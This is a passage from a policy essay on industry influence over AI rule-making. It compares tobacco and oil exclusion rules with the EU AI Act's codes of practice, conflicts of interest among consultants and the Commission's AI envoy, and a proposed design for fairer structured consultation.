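| The companies' interest conflicts irreconcilably with the aim of the rule | Yes | Largely, for companies that stay in oil | On some questions |
| The drafters can get the knowledge they need elsewhere | Yes | Mostly | Only in part |
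| Organisers can enforce the exclusion | Against trade associations; less well against government delegates | Not against government delegates | Against developers' own staff; less well against people with ties to them |
| The lobbying would not simply move elsewhere | No | No | No |

The tobacco industry's interests are irreconcilable with public health because cigarettes kill many of the people who use them as intended, so a successful health policy shrinks the market. Philip Morris International points to its "less harmful alternatives", such as heated tobacco, but the guidelines make no exception for companies that sell them.

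The conflict is nearly as sharp for oil, because limiting climate change means burning far less of it. But economies will still use some oil during the transition, and a company can move into another business, as Denmark's Ørsted did with wind power. COPs also cover subjects in which oil companies have less at stake, such as adaptation to a warmer climate.

The AI Act, by contrast, allows companies to sell AI models that meet its requirements. A developer can make money from a safe model, and may gain from a rule that stops careless rivals from undercutting it. Developers do have a conflict of interest on narrower questions, where a stricter rule would cost them money or delay a release: whether they must reveal which books they trained a model on, who pays when a model causes harm, and how long a release must wait for outside tests. People who believe that nobody should build more powerful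 AI will see developers much as health campaigners see cigarette makers, but neither the code nor the European standards aim to stop companies from building it.

Much of the knowledge needed to regulate tobacco and oil comes from outside those industries. Doctors and statisticians established what smoking does without the industry's help, and a health ministry can require companies to report ingredients and sales. Climate scientists can likewise measure warming without help from oil companies. Oil companies do know more than outsiders about their own wells and pipelines, and that knowledge is useful for a rule on methane leaks, but a COP rarely negotiates at that level of detail.

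People drafting AI rules depend on companies for information more than climate negotiators do. Researchers can test a model through its public interface, and can study it more closely if the developer has released its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But for most leading models, only the developer can see the training data, the unreleased versions and the results of internal tests. Someone writing a rule about testing during training needs to know what happens at that stage.

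Governments have started to build their own expertise. The United Kingdom announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States set up a counterpart. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release. Because a company can withdraw this access, the testers have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The institutes also recruit from the companies. Two of the British institute's leading figures came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These recruits bring knowledge that the civil service lacked, and possibly some of their former employers' outlook.

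A legal power to demand information is a better substitute for having companies attend drafting sessions. The EU's AI Office now has that power, so for future revisions of the code it can obtain facts from a company without inviting it to a workshop. But officials still have to know what to ask, and a written request won't necessarily uncover a problem they hadn't thought of, which an engineer in the room may point out.

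**Enforcing the exclusion.** An AI summit's host decides whom to invite, and the AI Office controls who joins the drafting of a code, so both could turn away a developer's staff more easily than the UNFCCC secretariat could turn away an oil executive who holds a government badge. JTC 21 would have more trouble excluding them because it keeps no record of its experts' employers.

State ownership weakens any rule that excludes companies. The tobacco guidelines cover state-owned companies, but China, a Party to the treaty, owns the world's largest cigarette maker, and the agency that runs its tobacco monopoly has helped shape its policy under the treaty. The problem is bigger at climate conferences because in several oil-exporting countries the oil company's income is also the government's. The leading Western AI developers are privately owned, so a host government could exclude them without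 excluding a state. But governments that invest in national AI champions, or rely on them for defence, may still represent their interests.

It is also hard to say who else should count as the industry. Excluding only model developers would still admit their consultants, the think tanks they fund and large customers that want the same lighter rules, but excluding everyone with ties to AI companies would remove many of the academics who understand the technology, because companies fund a good deal of AI research. The tobacco guidelines cover anyone working to further the industry's interests. That approach works better for tobacco, because respectable scientists avoid tobacco money, than it would for AI, where a company grant or a former job at a company is an ordinary part of a career in the field.

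For all three industries, the weakest premise in the case for exclusion is that companies kept out of the room would not lobby elsewhere. Philip Morris International took its complaints to trade officials, whose job is to help European exporters, and used them to press governments outside the EU. Oil companies can lobby governments long before a COP opens. Google and Microsoft sent their papers on the EU code to member states even though they could talk to the drafters directly, so closing the workshops to them would hardly have stopped their lobbying.

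Moving the lobbying to national ministries can still reduce its effect. A ministry that passes on a company's request has to defend it to other ministries and governments, and may decide it isn't worth the trouble. But the public might learn even less about this lobbying than about a workshop. Small companies and start-ups would probably lose the most, because they can't keep lobbyists in Berlin, Paris and Rome.

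There is a much weaker case for a total ban on AI companies than for the tobacco rule, because the companies' conflict of interest depends on the question under discussion and some of the knowledge needed to draft the rules exists only inside the companies.

### When companies ask for regulation

AI developers also answer the comparison with tobacco by saying that several of them want rules. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California law that requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the White House accord of September 2026 only "a start".

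Cigarette and oil companies have asked for regulation too. Philip Morris backed the 2009 American law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Rivals nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because its limits on advertising would make it harder to challenge the leading brand. ExxonMobil supported a carbon tax for years. In 2021 Greenpeace investigators secretly recorded an ExxonMobil lobbyist, who said that such a tax would never happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. The company's chief executive, Darren Woods, said the remarks did not represent its position.

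There is also evidence of mixed motives among AI companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told US senators that the most powerful models should need a licence. The next month *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials for lighter treatment under the AI Act. A company can consistently want strict rules for a few dangerous models and light ones for ordinary products. But both positions also suit a company that can afford a licence and sells many ordinary products.

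An AI developer may support regulation both because it fears a catastrophe and because it fears that cautious companies will lose customers to reckless ones. Drafters can check whether a company that supports regulation in public also accepts the clauses that would cost it money, such as an outside test that could delay its next release. This is more useful than trying to settle which motive is stronger. The company may accept some clauses and resist others, so the case for keeping it out of the drafting may also vary by clause.

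### Evidence from companies, drafting by others

Under a partial firewall, companies can supply facts, answer questions and criticise drafts, but only people without a stake in the outcome write the rules and decide on them. The tobacco guidelines recommend something close to this. Drafters can still use most of what companies know, and the firewall can be justified without claiming that companies' interests conflict with the public's on every point.

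The code of practice formally had such a firewall already, since independent chairs wrote the text. In JTC 21, by contrast, company employees draft the standards themselves.

Removing those employees from JTC 21 would leave the committee with too few people who can write a technical test. Dividing the work would be more practical. Engineers could specify how to measure whether hiring software rejects older applicants more often, while a public authority decides how large a difference the law tolerates. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 ended with a similar division, because the Commission itself ruled on the concept of risk. The two tasks can't always be separated, since the choice of measure can determine which products pass. But the authority could at least approve that choice and would be accountable for it.

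At the AI summits, a partial firewall would keep companies out of the room while governments negotiate their declaration. The companies' own pledges are harder to deal with. Under a tobacco-style rule, governments could not endorse a company-written pledge offered in place of law, but they could still hear what a company promises to do. A host could let companies publish their promises without presenting them as part of the governments' agreement.

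Two European cases show how a partial firewall can leak, through the people who assist the drafters and the people who advise their superiors.

### The consultants behind the code

The AI Office hired outside help for the drafting of the code. The contract went to a consortium of Wavestone, a French consultancy; Intellera, an Italian one; and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that all three had ties to companies that the code would cover:

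- Wavestone announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt the AI assistant Copilot. It won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was already supporting the AI Office.
- Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others, bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, and in return can join task forces on EU policy and have input on the think tank's research priorities.

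Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants managed relations with participants, handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. The consultants did not write the code, but the last task gave them some power over it, because the chairs received hundreds of submissions on each draft and might never see a point that a summary left out. There is no public evidence that the consortium slanted a summary, but outsiders can't compare the summaries with the original comments to check.

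In 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that the Commission should have rejected the bid because its own tender specifications ruled out interests that might "negatively affect the contract performance".

The consultants have a partial defence in Wavestone's reported statement that it advised companies on the AI Act but had no providers of general-purpose models among its clients. That could be literally true even with the Microsoft partnership, if the French companies that adopted Copilot paid for Wavestone's services, but Wavestone would still earn money from the spread of Microsoft's product. Wavestone declined to tell the investigators what it had done for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy. The other two members did not respond, and the Commission had not replied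 by the time of publication.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that a tie to a company isn't automatically a conflict of interest. He thought these ties could be politically problematic, though not illegal. The important questions for him were whether the consortium had declared them and whether the Commission had checked for itself.

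The Commission had faced a similar complaint before. It chose BlackRock Investment Management, part of the world's largest asset manager, to study how EU banking rules should account for environmental and social risks. BlackRock held shares in banks and fossil-fuel companies that such rules could affect. The Commission had awarded the contract through a public tender, and BlackRock said its advisory division worked separately from its investment business, but in 2020 the Ombudsman ruled that the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest. Keating reports in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor* that the Ombudsman called on the Commission to update its guidelines for such contracts.

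BlackRock was to write the study itself, so its independence was harder to defend than that of consultants who organised meetings. The remedy is similar in both cases. A public body could require bidders to name their clients in the industry it is about to regulate. It could also publish its assessment of those ties and have comments handled by its own staff or by a contractor with no such ties. This would narrow the choice of contractors and might raise the price. That seems acceptable for summarising comments, which takes legal and technical understanding but no inside knowledge of a company.

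### The industrial AI envoy

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering group Siemens, as its first special envoy for industrial AI. According to the Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, his task is to advise President Ursula von der Leyen and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen and to produce a report. His brief includes data centres, high-performance computing and semiconductors. The post is unpaid and runs until the end of March 2027.

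Siemens has interests in the same field. In the summer of 2026, EU lawmakers exempted products covered by the EU's machinery rules from parts of the AI Act, and Siemens was one of the main supporters of the change, according to Világgazdaság's *Von der Leyen nevezte ki, most fél Brüsszel ellene fordult* (2026). Siemens has also joined European Tech Creators, a new lobby group that hopes to meet von der Leyen every quarter. It has benefited from strong demand for its products in AI data centres, according to Bluewin's *New AI advisor to the EU*.

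Snabe also holds board seats at Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and at the investment fund Temasek, which has holdings across the digital industry, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). In the same statement, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said Snabe owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies.

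*Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament raised concerns about the choice. Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby asked the Commission to revoke the appointment.

The Commission has made several arguments in its defence:

- Snabe would suspend his role on several boards, including those of the software company C3.ai and Google Cloud, during his term, and further safeguards would apply after it (Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026)).
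- He would bring expertise that the Commission lacked, and would advise on industry's use of AI, not on legislation (Padovanews' *Hagemann Snabe’s Influence on EU Policy*).
- His report would be public, and his advice open to scrutiny (Antena 3's *Scandal la Comisia Europeană*).

Snabe says he knows how to keep his roles strictly apart, according to HeadTopics' *Jim Hagemann Snabe lehnt KI-Kritik ab und warnt vor Interessenkonflikt bei Siemens*.

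Snabe's stepping back from Google Cloud and C3.ai removes two conflicts, but critics complain most about Siemens, where he remained chairman. Publishing the report helps people judge his recommendations, but it doesn't show how the Commission judged his interests. The Commission has refused on privacy grounds to release that assessment (Borak, 2026, *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*). Privacy may justify withholding details of his personal wealth, but it is a poor reason for not explaining which decisions he has to stay out of.

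On 10 September 2026, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's failure to answer the campaign groups' letter, as MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) explains, and gave the Commission until 29 September to respond. In November she turned to the appointment itself, a separate step that some coverage conflates with the first. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) covers whether the Commission followed those regulations and its rules on special advisers. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy* reports that she would examine how the Commission had identified, assessed and managed any conflict of interest. Opening an inquiry does not imply that the Commission broke a rule.

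Snabe delivered his first recommendations on 30 November, four months early. StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI* describes ten initiatives, including one to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. The document lists simpler rules as one of four ways to speed up progress. The Commission says the document reflects broad consultation with industry, policymakers and social partners. The Commission will now study the recommendations, and von der Leyen plans to review progress in March 2027.

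More data centres and simpler rules would both benefit Siemens. But the Commission had promised to cut regulation well before it appointed Snabe, and many people with no financial stake in the industry think Europe needs more computing capacity, so his recommendations are weak evidence that Siemens changed the Commission's mind. The appointment still let the chairman of a company with a stake in the outcome write a document that later proposals may build on. Under a partial firewall, Snabe could have shared his knowledge of factories and data centres with the Commission, while someone without a stake wrote the recommendations.

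## Would structured consultation limit capture in AI governance?

Companies still have a say under a partial firewall. Structured consultation settles in advance when they can give their views, who else can, and how the drafters reply. The climate talks have long had a simple version of this for observers.

### How the climate talks sort observers

Most NGOs at the climate talks belong to one of nine "constituencies", which the UNFCCC background note *Observer Organizations* describes as loose groups of accredited organisations with broadly similar interests. The constituencies mirror the nine "major groups" the UN uses in its work on sustainable development: business, environmental groups, farmers, Indigenous peoples, local governments, researchers, trade unions, women and youth. Each constituency organises itself and has one or more "focal points", who deal with the secretariat on its behalf.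 In April 2024 the International Chamber of Commerce was the focal point for business, according to a contact list from the UNFCCC (2024).

A constituency can make short statements in plenary meetings, if the chair allows time, and send written submissions when the Parties call for them. Its role in the UNFCCC's smaller specialist bodies varies. A UNFCCC table distinguishes "participants", who exchange views with the Parties, from "members", whom a constituency formally nominates to contribute alongside the Parties. The Parties can also close informal meetings to observers. In Bonn in June 2026, the environmental groups told negotiators that freedom of expression "requires presence in the rooms" (Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice's *SB64 Intervention* (2026)).

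The main advantage of this system is that a group's speaking time doesn't depend on its size. Climate Policy Info Hub, in an undated overview, estimates that environmental, research and business groups make up about 80% of the NGOs, and each of the other constituencies about 2% or less. Trade unions can still ask for the floor on the same terms as business, and the International Chamber of Commerce doesn't get a longer slot for bringing 148 people.

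The constituencies group participants crudely, though. An oil company and a wind-power company both belong to the business constituency, even if they want opposite things from the text. People with disabilities have only an informal group. According to the Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice, several constituencies asked in June 2026 for a formal one and for a simple digital visa system, since people can't use a speaking slot if they can't enter the country.

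The bigger problem is that constituencies cover only observer organisations, while nearly half of the people on Kick Big Polluters Out's COP30 list had government badges. Giving trade unions more speaking time would not affect an oil executive who is in the same delegation as the negotiators.

In 2022 the secretariat tried to improve the system. It held 20 focus groups with 157 representatives of observer organisations, received 72 written submissions and drew up about 300 action points, some of which it soon carried out (UNFCCC). This informal review covered observers but not government delegations. In June 2026 there was an open dialogue at the talks on integrity and transparency, including conflicts of interest. The Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice called it "only the beginning" and said it was the first in thirty years.

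### Why an open comment period is not enough

A simpler way to treat everyone equally is to let anyone comment in writing. US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final rule.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested how equally agencies respond to commenters by comparing almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules, from 1994 to 2001, with the changes agencies then made. The agencies tended to move the final rules towards what business commenters had asked for, but not towards what other groups wanted. The rules drew an average of only about 50 comments, so the result may not hold for a rule that attracts thousands. It also doesn't show that the agencies were wrong, since businesses may have had better arguments.

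Other researchers disagree about how large the business advantage is, and Tran and colleagues note that early studies found little evidence of one. Their review also suggests why it might exist. In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which take money and staff to produce. Most members of the public send something much shorter. Tran and colleagues set aside 10,452 comments on AI rules, including 8,327 from individuals, because comments that short were unlikely to contain much substance.

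Universities and civil society organisations can already compete in written comments, as their citations in the remaining comments show. I think changing the meetings and how drafters handle comments would help them more than a better comment form.

### What would make a consultation fairer

The drafters could meet each group for the same length of time and at the same stage. A meeting lets them ask follow-up questions, while a group that can only write in never learns what the drafters doubted. The stage matters too. During the drafting of the first code, for general-purpose models, the consumer organisation BEUC thanked the organisers for a civil society workshop held on 24 March 2025, but acknowledged that there was limited scope for substantial changes by then (*Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice*).

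Published minutes let other people check what the drafters heard. If a company says a test is technically impossible, an academic who has run that test can correct the claim, but only if she knows about it. For the first code, somebody had to request the notes of workshops and working groups through AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents.

Requiring written reasons makes it harder for drafters to change a text as a favour, because they need an explanation they can defend in public. But giving reasons can also become a formality. In Love's study, US agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups but then rejected those comments. It would therefore be better to require drafters to explain each change to a duty than to acknowledge each comment. Anyone could then look up a duty to find out why it was removed.

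Organisations with the fewest staff benefit most from having enough time to respond. Governments also had trouble keeping up with the first code. In spring 2025, members of the AI Board asked for longer consultation periods, according to minutes published by the European Commission.

Funding matters for the same reason, since a small organisation may have to choose between reading a draft and doing its normal work. The EU already gives grants to the Annex III organisations for their work on standards. But funding can make a group hesitate to criticise whoever pays it. Each group could choose its own funded representatives, as the climate constituencies choose their focal points, so that the regulator doesn't decide who gets funded to criticise it.

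### The advisory bodies AI governance already has

Article 67 of the AI Act creates an advisory forum, one of the Act's two advisory bodies. The Commission appoints its members for two years at a time, up to four years in total. It must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and small and large companies among the commercial members. Three standards bodies, including CEN and CENELEC, and two EU agencies have permanent seats.

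Like the UN climate constituencies, the EU AI Act's advisory forum guarantees places to different interests, except that the Commission chooses the people. The forum can give opinions to the Commission and the AI Board, but the Act requires only two meetings a year. That is too few to keep up with the drafting of a code when a new version appears every two or three months.

The scientific panel under Article 68 works more like a firewall, because its experts must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models and must declare their interests publicly. They advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks, which gives officials a source of expertise outside the companies. Neither the panel nor the forum was ready in time to help with the first code. In spring 2025, according to the AI Board's minutes, the Commission was still planning the forum and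 preparing the call for panel members.

The UN General Assembly set up a similar pair of bodies in 2025. One of them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, call it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, civil society and academics. Six months of consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions.

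The organisers sorted the submissions by type of sender. Governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A single ranking of all the submissions would have hidden that difference. But the Dialogue doesn't write binding rules, so companies have little at stake, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

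The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate. Its members must disclose conflicts of interest, whereas the EU requires its own panel to be independent of AI providers. The co-chairs of the UN panel, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva. They declined to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicise the evidence.

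Company leaders had other ways to reach governments that summer. In June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to the G7 summit, where they met leaders over a working lunch. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, a new AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a body of about 44 members that brings together heads of state, heads of UN agencies and industry executives, including some from Nvidia and Amazon. A company with a seat on the Commission has little need to speak at the Dialogue, much as an oil company whose staff hold government badges has little need of the business constituency.

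### A second code, with the same meetings for everyone

The EU soon had a chance to try a different procedure, when the AI Office began work in September 2025 on a code for marking and labelling AI-generated content, such as deepfakes. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Six independent experts wrote the code, with over 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society and elsewhere, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page.

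The European Commission said it would invite all participants to the plenaries, working groups and workshops, and the published procedure included no separate series of meetings for providers. One working group covered the duties of providers and the other those of "deployers", who use the systems. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) sat in both and published its comments on the first draft. The Commission also invited as observers organisations that had useful expertise but didn't meet the criteria for participants.

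The first workshops took place on 17 and 18 November 2025, a month before the first draft. Providers, civil society and academics attended together, and the Commission published minutes of all three meetings with a list of participants (European Commission, *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice*, 2025). Piracy Monitor's *EC AI Office* reports that notes from the third round, in May 2026, are also public.

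| | First code, 2024–25 | Labelling code, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop before the first draft | Model providers only | All groups |
| Separate workshops for providers | Four rounds by March 2025 | None in the published procedure |
| Minutes | Promised to participants, reportedly never sent | Public for at least the first and third rounds |
| List of participants | A participant asked for the names but did not get them | Public |
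| Time to comment on the last draft before the final text | 19 days | 25 days |
| Reasons for changes | General remarks by the chairs | General remarks by the chairs |

The public record shows how the participants disagreed. In the May meetings, companies objected to the cost and technical difficulty of the rules, while civil society groups and researchers wanted stronger safeguards (CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage*). Smaller firms warned that complicated watermarking would be easier for large platforms to handle. Such differences between smaller firms and the biggest companies are easy to miss when "industry" has a single seat.

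Companies could still make their case outside the procedure. On 11 December 2025, six days before the first draft, CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, hosted a discussion of the code with EU policymakers (CCIA Europe's *In Pictures* (2026)). Academics and civil society also attended as the group's guests.

Google's paper on the second draft is also public, in the German parliament's lobby register. It welcomes many of the changes since the first draft but complains that many provisions still lack a clear basis in the AI Act or are disproportionate. For the first code, people outside government learned of Google's requests from a leak. The register is only a partial solution, because the paper's reference number suggests it was uploaded on 30 June 2026, almost three weeks after the Commission published the final code.

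The consultation on the EU's transparency code lacked written reasons for each change. In the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the chairs and vice-chairs, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, say they tried to balance conflicting views and made measures voluntary if they went beyond the AI Act, but they don't say who had asked for which change. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), also by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, has no section that answers comments.

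Some duties became lighter between the second draft and the final code. Under the second draft, a company that wanted to use an alternative marking technique had to use "independently verified benchmarks" to prove that it worked. The final code lets companies rely on their own documented tests until recognised benchmarks exist, subject to review by the authorities. The draft also let a company use another firm's marking tool only if that firm had signed up to the code and shown the authorities that the tool complied. The final code drops that condition.

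These changes may be sensible, since nobody can meet a benchmark that doesn't exist yet, and small firms probably benefit from a wider choice of tools. They also match the complaints that companies made in May. Equal meetings let everyone see the disagreement, but unless the chairs give reasons, an outsider can't tell why they settled it as they did.

Companies did not boycott the labelling code, even though they had no workshops of their own while it was being drafted. It had 190 signatories by the summer of 2026 (CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers, and so did Meta, which had refused the first code (European Commission). But the labelling code requires less of companies than the first code. It covers watermarks and labels, not what a company must do about a dangerous model,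 so they had less reason to bargain over it. Signatories also get continued access, because the Commission promised to invite them to two task forces from September 2026.

### Redesigning one provider workshop

The first code's provider workshops in the week of 20 January 2025 make a good test case. At the time, Google and Microsoft wanted large-scale discrimination taken off the code's mandatory list of risks. A fairer version of those workshops could run like this:

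1. Two weeks beforehand, the AI Office publishes the questions that the chairs want answered, such as "Is large-scale discrimination specific to the most advanced models?"
2. Five groups (model providers, downstream companies, civil society, rightsholders and academics) each choose up to 30 people. The AI Office pays for the time of those whose organisations can't afford it.
3. Each group meets the chairs for two hours in the same week and discusses the same questions. The order changes from round to round, so that no group always has the last word.
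4. A company that wants to show the chairs confidential information, such as internal test results, submits it separately with a summary that others may read.
5. Within a week, the AI Office publishes minutes that state which organisations asked for which changes and why.
6. Everyone has two weeks to reply in writing to the other groups' requests.
7. With the next draft, the chairs publish a table of every duty that they added, removed or weakened, with the requests they had received and a short reason for each decision.

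The fourth step has a precedent in EU trade law. In anti-dumping cases, which concern imports sold at unfairly low prices, a company that gives the European Commission confidential figures generally has to provide a summary that the other side can read. If it refuses without good reason, the Commission may disregard the figures.

The main drawback is the time required. The five meetings take ten hours of the chairs' time, whereas one provider workshop took two. The minutes and replies then add three weeks, and the table of reasons perhaps another. The chairs had about six and a half weeks between the January workshops and the third draft, so they would have had less than three weeks to rewrite the text unless they published it later. Using the procedure for three drafts could add up to twelve weeks to a code that was already more than two months late. The chairs could save some of that time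 by revising undisputed passages while they wait for replies, and by using the full procedure only for disputed duties.

Money is a smaller problem. If the AI Office paid 20 people €400 a day for five days each, a round would cost €40,000. The number of people and the rate are assumptions, but even several times that sum would be modest for a code that applies across the EU.

Companies might also share less if a summary of what they say will reach competitors and journalists. The redesign reduces this risk by separating requests from facts. A company's request to remove a duty isn't a trade secret, so the minutes can attribute it by name. Its test results can stay confidential, provided that the chairs say when they relied on evidence that others couldn't see. Companies kept taking part in the labelling code after the Commission published minutes, which is somewhat reassuring, but watermarking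 methods are less sensitive than tests of whether a model can help with a cyber attack. To get the results of those tests, the AI Office may have to use its newer power to demand information.

A company could also avoid the workshop and make its request by email or over lunch, so the chairs and the AI Office would have to record every outside contact about the text in the same minutes. Those minutes still wouldn't cover papers sent only to national governments, as Google's and Microsoft's were.

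If the companies had made their request in the workshop, Article 19 and other critics could have answered it weeks before the third draft appeared. The chairs might still have moved discrimination to the weaker list, but they would have had to explain why.
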